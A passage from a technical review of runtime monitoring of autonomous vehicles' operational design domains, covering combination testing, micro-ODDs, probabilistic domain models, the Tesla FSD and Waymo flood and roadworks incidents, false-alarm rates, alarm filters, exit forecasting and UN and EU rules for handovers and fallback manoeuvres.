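The network was less accurate on uncovered images at every angle, which is good evidence that new pairs are harder. When the researchers treated every image in an affected region of the map as uncovered, the accuracy gap at 30° shrank from 25 percentage points to 11, so the particular combination mattered as well as the region.

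As a monitor, though, this test would have missed most of the errors. At 30°, the network misread roughly 2,500 images, and only about 180 of those contained a new pair. New pairs also made up 7% of pairs at both 15° and 75°, even though accuracy was 95% at 15° and 20% at 75°. The share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose steadily as accuracy fell, but calculating it requires a whole collection of new images, so a vehicle couldn't do it from the scene in front of it. Two of the four factors also come from the correct digit, which a monitor wouldn't have.

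Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal to Li and colleagues, who claimed that coverage doesn't correlate with errors on natural inputs. The results show a correlation, but only for one simple task and with suitable factors. Early experiments without the learned map showed no correlation. Someone who uses coverage to avoid listing interactions still has to list the right factors.

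*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulation, compromises between the two sides. It measures coverage of single categories and of selected pairs, such as type of interaction and level of risk, on the grounds that failures often arise from interactions between categories. Selecting pairs keeps the number of tests manageable, but it again requires knowing which pairs matter.

### Dividing an ODD into small parts

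Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, compiled a long list of factors for validating autonomous vehicles, in four groups: the ODD, the objects and events that the vehicle must detect and respond to, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and its management of faults. They argue that, for every combination across the four groups, developers must either make sure the vehicle handles it or declare it outside the intended operation.

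They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because events that are rare for one car happen often across a large fleet. For example, if 3,000 cars each drive 300 km a day, something that happens once in a million kilometres will happen to one of them almost every day. Their list supports the view that engineers can write down a great deal in advance. But they expect the list to be incomplete, and they note that a combination can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each of its factors separately.

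One way to make this manageable is to divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, propose. Each has strict limits, and developers calculate the worst case within them and can test the vehicle there. Their example is the gap that a car must keep to the vehicle ahead in case it brakes suddenly. In most situations this is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

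Here $v_r$ is the car's speed and $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes time $\rho$ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at $a$, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most $B$.

If both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h, the reaction time is half a second and the vehicle ahead can brake at 1 g, a following car that might brake at only 0.05 g on ice needs a gap of 695 metres. A following car that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs about 40 metres. A single rule for the whole ODD would therefore require the 695-metre gap even on a warm summer day, whereas separate rules for each micro-ODD would require it only on ice.

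This approach can validate combinations that nobody has tested. Suppose one micro-ODD covers speeds of 80 to 110 km/h in 10 to 20 mm/h of rain. If the car can stop in time at 110 km/h in 20 mm/h, it should also be able to stop at Q1, since less speed and less rain both make stopping easier. Engineers can therefore validate the whole region by testing that one worst case often enough. This works only if they know which conditions are worse. They usually do for braking, but perception may have no obvious worst case, since a camera might perform worse in light rain with a low sun than in heavy rain under cloud.

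The number of parts can also grow large. The published example has 42 combinations of braking ability for a single pair of speeds. Ten speed ranges for each vehicle would raise that to 4,200. Koopman and colleagues would therefore split a region only if this allows a substantially shorter gap in a common situation and the vehicle can reliably tell the parts apart. The rest of the ODD can remain in large regions where the vehicle drives very cautiously, for instance below 20 km/h. Safety within each part can be proved under the stated assumptions, but the vehicle may still be wrong about which part it is in. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) mentions both work on micro-ODDs for remotely driven trains and Colwell's idea of restricting the domain after a fault.

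### Impossible, rare and common combinations

Counting combinations gives them all equal weight, although some never occur and others occur every day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives each combination a probability, with obstacle detection for automatic trains as the main example. A developer first enters how often each condition occurs by itself, such as the share of the year with snow, and then describes how the conditions depend on one another. Software uses this information to calculate the joint probabilities.

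To take invented numbers, suppose it snows 5% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. If the two were independent, snow in warm weather would occur 3.5% of the time. The developer instead sets

$$P(\text{snow} \mid \text{warm or hot}) = 0.$$

All the snow then has to fall in cold weather, so the combination of snow and cold rises from 1.5% to 5%, while the totals for snow and for cold stay the same. Ruling out one pair of values also removes 4% of the 9.8 million complete combinations in the earlier example.

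Other dependencies are only tendencies. Visibility is usually good when the sun is high, for instance, but midday fog does occur. Wiesbrock represents this with a noise setting $\beta$. If the classes run from 0 (clear) to 3 (foggy), a class $k$ steps from the expected one gets an initial weight of

$$e^{-\beta k^2},$$

and the software then rescales the weights so that each condition keeps its overall frequency. With $\beta = 1$, the weights for clear, dusty, very dusty and foggy are 1, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0001. Fog at midday is then rare but possible, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it less rare.

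Teams need to distinguish rare combinations from impossible ones carefully, because they will not test what they have ruled out. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a 2026 doctoral proposal with no results yet, Rabe proposes using logical constraints to remove implausible scenarios and requiring a minimum amount of data for each of the others. One of the proposal's examples of an implausible scenario is a car crossing a highway, which is rare but possible, since a driver who loses control can end up across the lanes. If a vehicle's sensors report a supposedly impossible combination, the monitor should flag it, because either a sensor or the model is wrong.

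Wiesbrock also objects that combinatorial testing of AI systems ignores how often combinations occur. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are reversed. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict average performance, but testing in realistic proportions is a poor way to assess rare and dangerous combinations. A combination that occurs in one in 100,000 situations will probably not appear in 10,000 tests. The model can also generate test cases for one subset, such as fast driving in heavy rain, with all other conditions in realistic proportions.

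### An experiment for a particular vehicle

No general result can settle whether engineers can list the important interactions, because the answer depends on the vehicle. A team could find out for its own vehicle as follows:

1. Before seeing any new results, the engineers write down every interaction that they consider important and turn each into a conditional rule.
2. They build a joint test, such as a record of triples, from the tests already done.
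3. They use a probabilistic model to generate new combinations that satisfy all the limits and rules but that the joint test flags. They generate extra cases for rare combinations and leave out impossible ones.
4. They run the vehicle in these combinations, in simulation or on a closed track, with both monitors switched off.
5. They compare the failure rate with that in combinations that both monitors accept.

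If the two rates are similar, the list probably includes the interactions that matter, and most of the joint test's flags would be false alarms. A clearly higher rate in the new combinations would mean the list is incomplete.

The number of runs needed depends on how often the vehicle fails, for example by coming too close to another car. Suppose it fails in 1% of runs in accepted combinations. Distinguishing this from a 2% failure rate takes about 800 runs by a standard formula that Wiesbrock gives for planning tests, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 100,000, it would take about 800,000 runs, which is realistic only in simulation.

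An average could still hide a few very dangerous combinations, so the team should also investigate every failure. It can reset one condition at a time to an ordinary value and repeat the run to see whether the failure disappears. This shows how many conditions were needed to cause the failure, as in the NIST studies. If braking failures all involved two or three conditions from the engineers' list, while perception failures involved five that nobody had suspected, the team could keep written rules for braking and use a joint test for perception.

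## Conditions that were not listed, not measured or not acted on

A team can only count and test combinations of conditions it has listed. On the road, a vehicle can also fail because a condition is missing from the list, its sensors measure a listed condition incorrectly, or its software responds badly to a correctly measured condition.

People therefore disagree about how many real failures better boundary tests would prevent. Supporters of such tests argue that a car can't drive into a flood if its limits keep it away from flooded areas, however badly its software handles water. Sceptics reply that someone or something must first detect the flood risk, and that no boundary will fix a car that detects deep water and drives on. Incidents involving Waymo and Tesla in 2026 give some support to each side.

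### A variable that nobody included

Suppose the car from the speed and rain example is travelling at 110 km/h ten minutes after a storm. The rain has stopped, so the monitor receives a speed of 110 km/h and a rainfall rate of 0 mm/h, which is condition B. But the team validated B on a dry road, and this road is still wet. The stopping-distance formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 84 km/h for the wet road.

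Any monitor that accepts B and uses only speed and rain will accept this case too. Both values are in range, the point is a corner of the hull, and the distance to the nearest validated condition is zero. The rule that limits speed to 84 km/h in rain also accepts it, because no rain is falling.

More generally, let $x$ be the variables that the monitor receives and $z$ one that it doesn't. If $(x, z_1)$ is inside the domain and $(x, z_2)$ is outside, the monitor treats them alike. Suppose a share $p$ of the occasions on which the vehicle meets $x$ lie outside the domain because of $z$. If the monitor accepts $x$, it misses all of those exits, and if it flags $x$, it raises a false alarm on the remaining $1-p$. For example, if the road is wet on 5% of the rain-free occasions at 110 km/h, the monitor either misses that 5% or flags the 95% that are dry. More tests or a better-shaped boundary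 can't improve on this, so the team has to add a variable, such as the wetness of the road.

Kaakai and colleagues, writing about aviation, call such cases "novelty" data. They classify the data that a learned component may receive by how the data relate to its ODD. Nominal data lie inside the ODD and belong there, while outliers lie outside it. Novelty data lie inside the ODD as its developers described it, but would have been outside if the description had included at least one more parameter. Despite the name, a novelty monitor may well accept such data, because they look ordinary. A missing parameter can also cause the opposite mistake, making data that belong inside the ODD look like outliers.

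One example is a takeoff component whose operational design domain (ODD) is defined by altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The ODD does not include air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at the same true speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. In the example, the component operates inside its ODD at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet but gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225.

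The numbers are only illustrative. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so a fall from Mach 0.3 to 0.225 at constant speed would need air at about 190 °C. If the air were 20 degrees warmer than standard at that altitude, Mach 0.3 would become about 0.29. Temperature matters more because warm air is thinner, which reduces both lift and engine thrust. A component with only altitude and Mach number as inputs can't account for these effects.

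Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data during operation, because if it could, the developers would already have included the relevant feature among the ODD's parameters. This argument is convincing for a monitor that checks only those parameters, but too strong for monitors in general. An image-based detector might react to the shine of a wet road even if nobody had listed wet roads, though such detectors are only a partial remedy. Kaakai and colleagues also accept that a monitor can sometimes detect the effects of novelty data, for instance when the component's output leaves its permitted range. Similarly, a car could compare its deceleration with the deceleration expected for the brake pressure applied, and reduce its speed if the two differ.

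But they mainly recommend looking harder for parameters during development. Developers usually find the missing ones through testing, ODD reviews or service records, and then redefine the domain.

### Conditions that sensors measure late or badly

Adding road wetness to the list helps only if the vehicle can measure it. Braking depends on friction, which a car can estimate from its tyres mainly when it brakes, accelerates or corners hard, and by then it is already on the slippery surface. Rainfall measured by a gauge at an airport may differ from rainfall on the road. A car usually has to estimate visibility using the same cameras that poor visibility impairs.

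A modest error in estimating friction changes the permitted speed a great deal. If the true friction on a wet road is 0.35, the highest safe speed with an 80-metre view is 84 km/h, but an estimate that can be wrong by 0.1 either way could put it anywhere between 71 and 96 km/h. A cautious monitor with an estimate of 0.35 would hold the car to 71 km/h, because the true value could be 0.25.

Estimates from images can work for one condition and fail for another. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues' image-property check rejected about 78% of the pictures with medium fog but only about 20% of those with medium frosted blur. A developer who tested the check only on fog would have been far too confident in it.

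A data-handling error can also make a condition outside the domain appear to be inside it. Kaakai and colleagues call the result "inlier" data. In their example, an aircraft is at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet, but a scaling mistake turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. The takeoff component then receives values that look normal and gives the wrong response for the real altitude. They suggest comparing independent sources that work in different ways. For a wet road, these could be a camera, a rain sensor and the regional weather service, with the car acting on the worst of the three readings.

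### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a Tesla system that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone, and a person must watch the road throughout.

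NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the reasons. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's replies also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

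Tesla clearly had glare, fog and dust on its list, since it built a detector for poor visibility. The crashes therefore belong mostly in the second class, conditions that were listed but not measured, or not measured in time. The phrase "or both" prevents a firm classification of each crash, because the software may have recognised the fog early but warned late, in which case the fault lay in the response.

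Tesla has since updated the detector. According to the company's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is weak evidence that the update solves the problem, because it might not have prevented those three crashes and presumably would not have prevented the other six.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in every second of that delay. NHTSA also asked for counts of missed detections and false alarms, and whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards, a trade-off involved in setting any monitor's threshold. Tesla's reply was due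 on 12 August.

The letter also asks whether statements such as the post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate. If a developer declares no limit on visibility, fog can never take the vehicle outside its declared domain, and a monitor can only check whether the cameras are working well enough.

The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and was continuing in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The same article describes a crash that month in Fairfield, California, where a Tesla drove past the cones and flares of a closed motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that the cameras' visibility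 was reduced, so the crash can't yet be classified.

### Waymo and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless cars have also entered closed parts of motorways (freeways, in the American sources). The company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and amended its filing in July, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing describes two groups of events:

- In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo counted six such events.
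- In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. This is a failure to measure a condition that was almost certainly listed, since closed ramps are an ordinary part of motorway driving. For the Bay Area, Waymo states that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first would be a failure to measure and the second a failure to act. Waymo doesn't attribute either cause to a particular car in the filing.

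The second cause resembles a novel combination. A car may handle roadworks and other hazards well separately, but make the wrong choice when avoiding one means driving into the other. A record of tested pairs could have shown whether the team had ever tried roadworks with another hazard nearby, but only if someone had first made "another hazard nearby" one of the factors.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The company improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down in this case follows the same reasoning as predictors of unsafe behaviour, where a small probability of a serious failure is enough to justify a response. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed motorway driving on 25 June and finished the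 installation by 29 June.

The incidents recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*; date from The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The next day, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back the traffic behind them, which is called a traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its other markets.

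The published statements about November do not reveal whether the cars recognised the closure. The traffic break was plausibly missing from the list of conditions, because it has no fixed signs or cones and recognising it depends on understanding what the officers are doing. But the software may equally have recognised the patrol cars and chosen a bad response.

A ban on freeways is a coarse range check on road type. It keeps the cars out of freeway roadworks, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

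### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo entered a flooded road, and the current pulled it in. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for the recall of 3,791 vehicles, the road had a 40 mph speed limit and the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

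This is the clearest example of a vehicle measuring a condition without responding adequately to it. A hull of speed and rainfall might have flagged the storm. The car already had better information, because it had detected the water itself, but it needed a rule to stop.

The filing does not explain why the software continued, though the word "potentially" suggests that the software was uncertain. If the car detected the water but not its depth, the decisive variable was missing. A rule for that situation would have to treat water of unknown depth as too deep.

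On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its fleet from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This rule combines conditions on weather, location and road speed, and people wrote it rather than deriving it from data. It makes a car less likely to encounter deep water but doesn't change what the car does if that happens. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the recall on 11 May. The final remedy was still in development then, and Waymo had to submit an amended report describing it.

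Despite the new limits, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May because its cars had difficulty avoiding flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a car in Atlanta drove into a flooded street after the company had issued an update for the problem. Engadget calls it a software update, whereas NHTSA describes the interim change as tighter weather constraints and new maps. If NHTSA's description is right, the Atlanta car may have responded to water in the same way as the one in San Antonio. These accounts don't report the rainfall, the road speed or whether the cars detected the water, so the later events in Atlanta and Texas can't be classified.

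San Francisco flooded on 18 November. The city centre received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote operators took half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane.

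Unlike the car in San Antonio, these cars stopped. That may have been the correct response to water, although stopping in a junction is also hazardous. The water may instead have disabled them, as CBS News reported of a car on Bayshore Boulevard. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

The classification is easier for the fleet as a whole, because Waymo had measured the storm and responded too late. A spokesperson said that the company had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but Waymo suspended the service only at about 11 a.m., after cars had already become stuck.

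San Francisco's daily rainfall was about half of San Antonio's, so a daily rain limit set just below the San Antonio total would have let the cars keep driving in San Francisco. Daily totals don't measure how fast the rain fell, but even an hourly figure would be an imperfect substitute for water depth, which also depends on drains, slopes and, on the coast, the tide.

Five days later, Waymo acted earlier, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast storms, when San Francisco was also expecting exceptionally high tides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A forecast is less precise than a sensor on the car, but it is available before any car reaches the water. Waymo launched in Denver in September and was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, according to the same report. It has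 therefore probably not validated its vehicles for all the weather in the cities it serves, and it pauses service for the rest.

### Which monitor could have helped

| Event | Classification | Check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, nine crashes | listed; not measured, or measured too late | a visibility sensor independent of the cameras |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April | listed, not measured | a geofence around each planned closure |
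| Waymo, Bay Area, May | not measured or not acted on | a rule against crossing a line of cones |
| Waymo, Route 101, November | unclear | a geofence if the closure was planned, otherwise the cone rule |
| Waymo, traffic break, November | unclear, possibly not listed | a feature monitor, if the scene looked unfamiliar |
| Waymo, San Antonio, April | measured, not acted on | a rule to stop for water of unknown depth |
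| Waymo, Atlanta and Texas, May | unclear | an earlier pause based on forecasts |
| Waymo, San Francisco, November | fleet: acted on too late; cars: unclear | a pause based on rain, drainage and tides |

Most of these checks are simple limits or conditional rules, and none needs a convex hull or a density estimate. This is only weak evidence in favour of written rules, because it is easy to name the right rule after the event. A distance monitor that included water on the road among its variables might also have flagged the San Antonio case without a specific rule, if the team had no successful tests in similar water, but the car would still have had to act on the flag.

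Neither side of the dispute can show that its kind of fix worked. Waymo tightened its weather limits in April, but a car entered a flooded street in Atlanta the next month. In June it improved how its software recognizes and responds to roadworks, but cars entered a closure in November. Both fixes may still have prevented many other incidents, but judging that would require the number of floods and closures the cars avoided, which the recall filings don't include.

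No case in the table can definitely be attributed to a missing variable. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because investigators look for conditions that already have names. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting even of crashes in fog and glare. A crash caused by a condition that no one records would probably be classified as an unexplained error by the software or the driver.

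## False alarms, warning time and what the vehicle does after a flag

Many of the checks that might have helped Waymo and Tesla would also stop vehicles that were in no danger. A fleet that pauses whenever forecasters expect heavy rain will cancel many trips that would have ended safely. Supporters of strict monitors accept losing those trips because no safety case covers a vehicle outside its domain. Supporters of permissive monitors reply that a vehicle that keeps stopping is of little use and endangers the traffic behind it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, requires them both to respond when they leave their ODD and to adapt to traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow.

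### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor runs twenty checks, and each wrongly flags 1% of valid moments. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them flags a given valid moment is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, so the monitor wrongly flags about 18% of valid moments. To reduce the monitor's rate to 1%, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of valid moments.

The total would stay at 1% if all the checks erred at the same moments, and would reach 20% if their errors never overlapped. Assuming independent errors gave a close estimate in Dario and colleagues' experiment on landing aircraft. It predicted that their three monitors would together reject about 40% of the correct results, and they rejected 39%.

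The number of false flags also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. A monitor that checks conditions twice a second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so a 1% error rate means 72 false flags an hour. Even one error in 100,000 decisions produces a false flag about every 14 hours.

### What share of flags are real

Exits are usually rare, so false flags can easily outnumber real ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of moments outside the domain, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are real is

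$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For an invented example, suppose that a vehicle is outside its domain in one moment out of 1,000 and that the monitor catches 95% of those moments. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 are outside, and the monitor flags 95 of them:

| False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 95 | 17,982 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
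| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Detecting every exit from the domain, instead of 95% of them, would raise the middle figure only to 9.1%. Weather has a much larger effect: if the vehicle is outside its domain 5% of the time during a storm, 83% of the same monitor's flags are real then, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

It may be worth acting on a monitor's flags even if only 8.7% of them are correct. By the rule in the section on predicting unsafe behaviour, the vehicle should act on such a flag if missing an exit from the operating domain is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true if the vehicle only slows down for a few seconds, but it may not be if the vehicle stops on a motorway.

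### Waiting before raising the alarm

A persistence filter raises an alarm only after several flags in a row. If the monitor checks every half-second and the filter needs three flags, the alarm comes one second after the first flag. At 110 km/h, the car travels 31 metres in that second.

The filter also ignores any exit too short to produce three flags. This helps when lane lines disappear for a moment, but not when the car crosses a patch of black ice. The filter can also delay the alarm further, because a single missed reading restarts the count. If the monitor has a 95% chance of flagging each reading outside the domain, independently of the others, it has an 86% chance of flagging the first three. A rule that needs three flags out of the last five readings can tolerate up to two misses.

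EU law has a rule that works much like a persistence filter. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. If the car only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary positioning error, and then confirms that it is inside, it may continue immediately. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h, so they travel at most about 8 metres during a one-second delay.

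Hysteresis, another common filter, uses separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the domain. Suppose a car may drive in up to 20 mm/h of rain. If the readings alternate between 19 and 21, a single threshold switches the alarm on or off at every reading. With a separate re-entry threshold, the alarm starts at 21 and stays on until the rain falls to, say, 15. This does not delay the first alarm, but it delays the return to service. If the rain settles at 17 mm/h for an hour, the car stays out of service for that hour, even though it was allowed to drive in the same rain before the alarm.

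### Why successive readings are not independent

If each reading has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. At two readings a second, a filter that needs three consecutive flags would then raise a false alarm about once every 140 hours.

But rain, light and dirt on a lens barely change in half a second, so whatever caused one false flag will probably cause the next. If 1% of valid readings still produce a false flag, but each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, false flags arrive in bursts that last five seconds on average. There are about seven bursts an hour, and about six of them last long enough to pass the filter and cause a false alarm, even though the error rate per reading is the same as before.

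Missed readings also cluster. A monitor that catches 95% of readings outside the domain may still miss all twenty readings in the ten seconds after an exit, if they share a kind of blur that it can't detect. At least one detection would be almost certain if the misses were independent.

A guarantee per reading therefore gives little information about a whole drive. A 1% limit on false alarms, such as one set by a conformal threshold, allows a monitor to flag one reading in every 100, or to flag every reading on one drive in 100 and none on the others, if the drives are equally long. A developer who wants a limit per drive can score each drive by its most unusual reading and calibrate on those scores. A 1% limit then requires at least 99 held-out drives, rather than 99 readings.

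### Forecasting an exit

The dependence that weakens a persistence filter also makes forecasting possible, because current conditions contain information about the next few seconds. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, use this to warn a driver before the car leaves its domain. Their domain $\mathcal{G}$ covers the road environment, the car's behaviour and the state of the vehicle, such as its tyre pressure. In a simple version of their model, the true conditions $F_t$ drift randomly and the sensors measure them with some noise:

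$$F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t, \qquad G_t = F_t + V_t.$$

Here $W_t$ is the drift in one time step, $V_t$ is the measurement noise and $G_t$ is the reading. From the data so far, $D_t$, the software calculates the probability that the conditions will be outside the domain $k$ steps later:

$$P(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t).$$

It issues a standard warning if this probability exceeds one threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one. An example in the paper uses a horizon of five seconds, divided into ten half-second steps. The horizon should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer.

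To see how this works with invented numbers, take a rain limit of 20 mm/h, a typical drift of 0.5 mm/h per step, and thresholds of 10% and 30%. Let measurement noise and uncertainty about the present rainfall add a variance of 1.5. The forecast five seconds ahead then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10 \times 0.5^2 + 1.5} = 2$ mm/h. If the variation follows a bell curve, the results are:

| Estimated rain now | Chance of exceeding 20 mm/h in 5 seconds | Warning |
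|---|---|---|
| 17 mm/h | 7% | none |
| 18 mm/h | 16% | standard |
| 19 mm/h | 31% | critical |

Looking further ahead makes the forecast less certain. With a ten-second horizon, the chance that rain at 17 mm/h will exceed the limit rises from 7% to 12%, which is enough to trigger a standard warning. The driver gets more time, but after most of those warnings the rain will stay within the limit.

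This simple model has no trend, so its mean forecast is the present level of rain, even when rain has been rising steadily. The general framework allows models with a trend. The calculation also covers only the moment $k$ steps ahead, so it can underestimate the chance of a brief exit before then. For a pure random walk, the chance of crossing the limit at some point during those $k$ steps is up to twice the chance of being beyond it at the end.

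In the method of Ríos Insua and colleagues, $\mathcal{G}$ doesn't have to be a box and could be a convex hull of speed and rain. The forecast could then warn that a car at 70 km/h is approaching a combination such as Q1, even if neither variable is near its own limit. However, the forecast can't show whether the hull is right, and the evidence for the method comes from a simulated case study.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jiang and colleagues that links ODD monitoring to a switch to a reduced form of driving before normal performance becomes unsafe.

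### What the law requires at a domain limit

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars whose driver must be available to take over. As adopted in 2020, it requires the car to request a takeover when it can't continue. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It may begin sooner if there is a severe failure. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the request early enough to stop before it gets there. For an unplanned event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026.

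The EU's 2022 rules apply to vehicles that need no driver, for example on a fixed route or in a defined area. They are in force, and the March 2026 amendment left these duties unchanged:

- The vehicle must recognise its ODD boundaries, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits.
- On reaching a boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any operator, on board or remote.
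- It must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place.
- It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

The vehicle must recognise conditions including rain, fog, light and road category, but the manufacturer sets the boundaries. Whether Q1 counts as an exit therefore depends on how the manufacturer wrote the ODD. If the ODD includes a joint limit on speed and rain, a car that predicts heavier rain can slow down and remain inside it. The European Commission lists a temporary speed reduction as one possible strategy for handling ODD boundaries.

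The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet in force. The forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Member countries were given six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Blocking it would require objections from more than a fifth of them. A parallel global technical regulation, number 26, needs a further step in each country. Countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national law, or to explain why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

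Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle reaches when it can't continue. A British working paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives ODD exit as one reason for entering that state, but also lists open questions about how the state is defined and what must happen afterwards.

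Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed firmer handover rules in the same month. If the person isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the vehicle would have to abandon the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. If there is too little time for a handover, it would have to fall back directly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new standard, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, already contains a similar duty for Level 3 systems and requires them to be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre.

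### How far a car travels during a warning

At 110 km/h, a car covers 30.6 metres per second, or about 306 metres in 10 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over in that time, the car needs another 117 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². It must therefore identify the limit of its operating domain roughly 423 metres in advance.

| Source of the warning | Distance | Time at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
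| Camera in poor visibility | 80 m | 2.6 s |
| Long-range sensor | 200 m | 6.5 s |
| Map or weather report | 5 km | 164 s |

(The distances are examples, though 200 metres is the shorter of the two sensor ranges in Nenchev's cruise-control study.)

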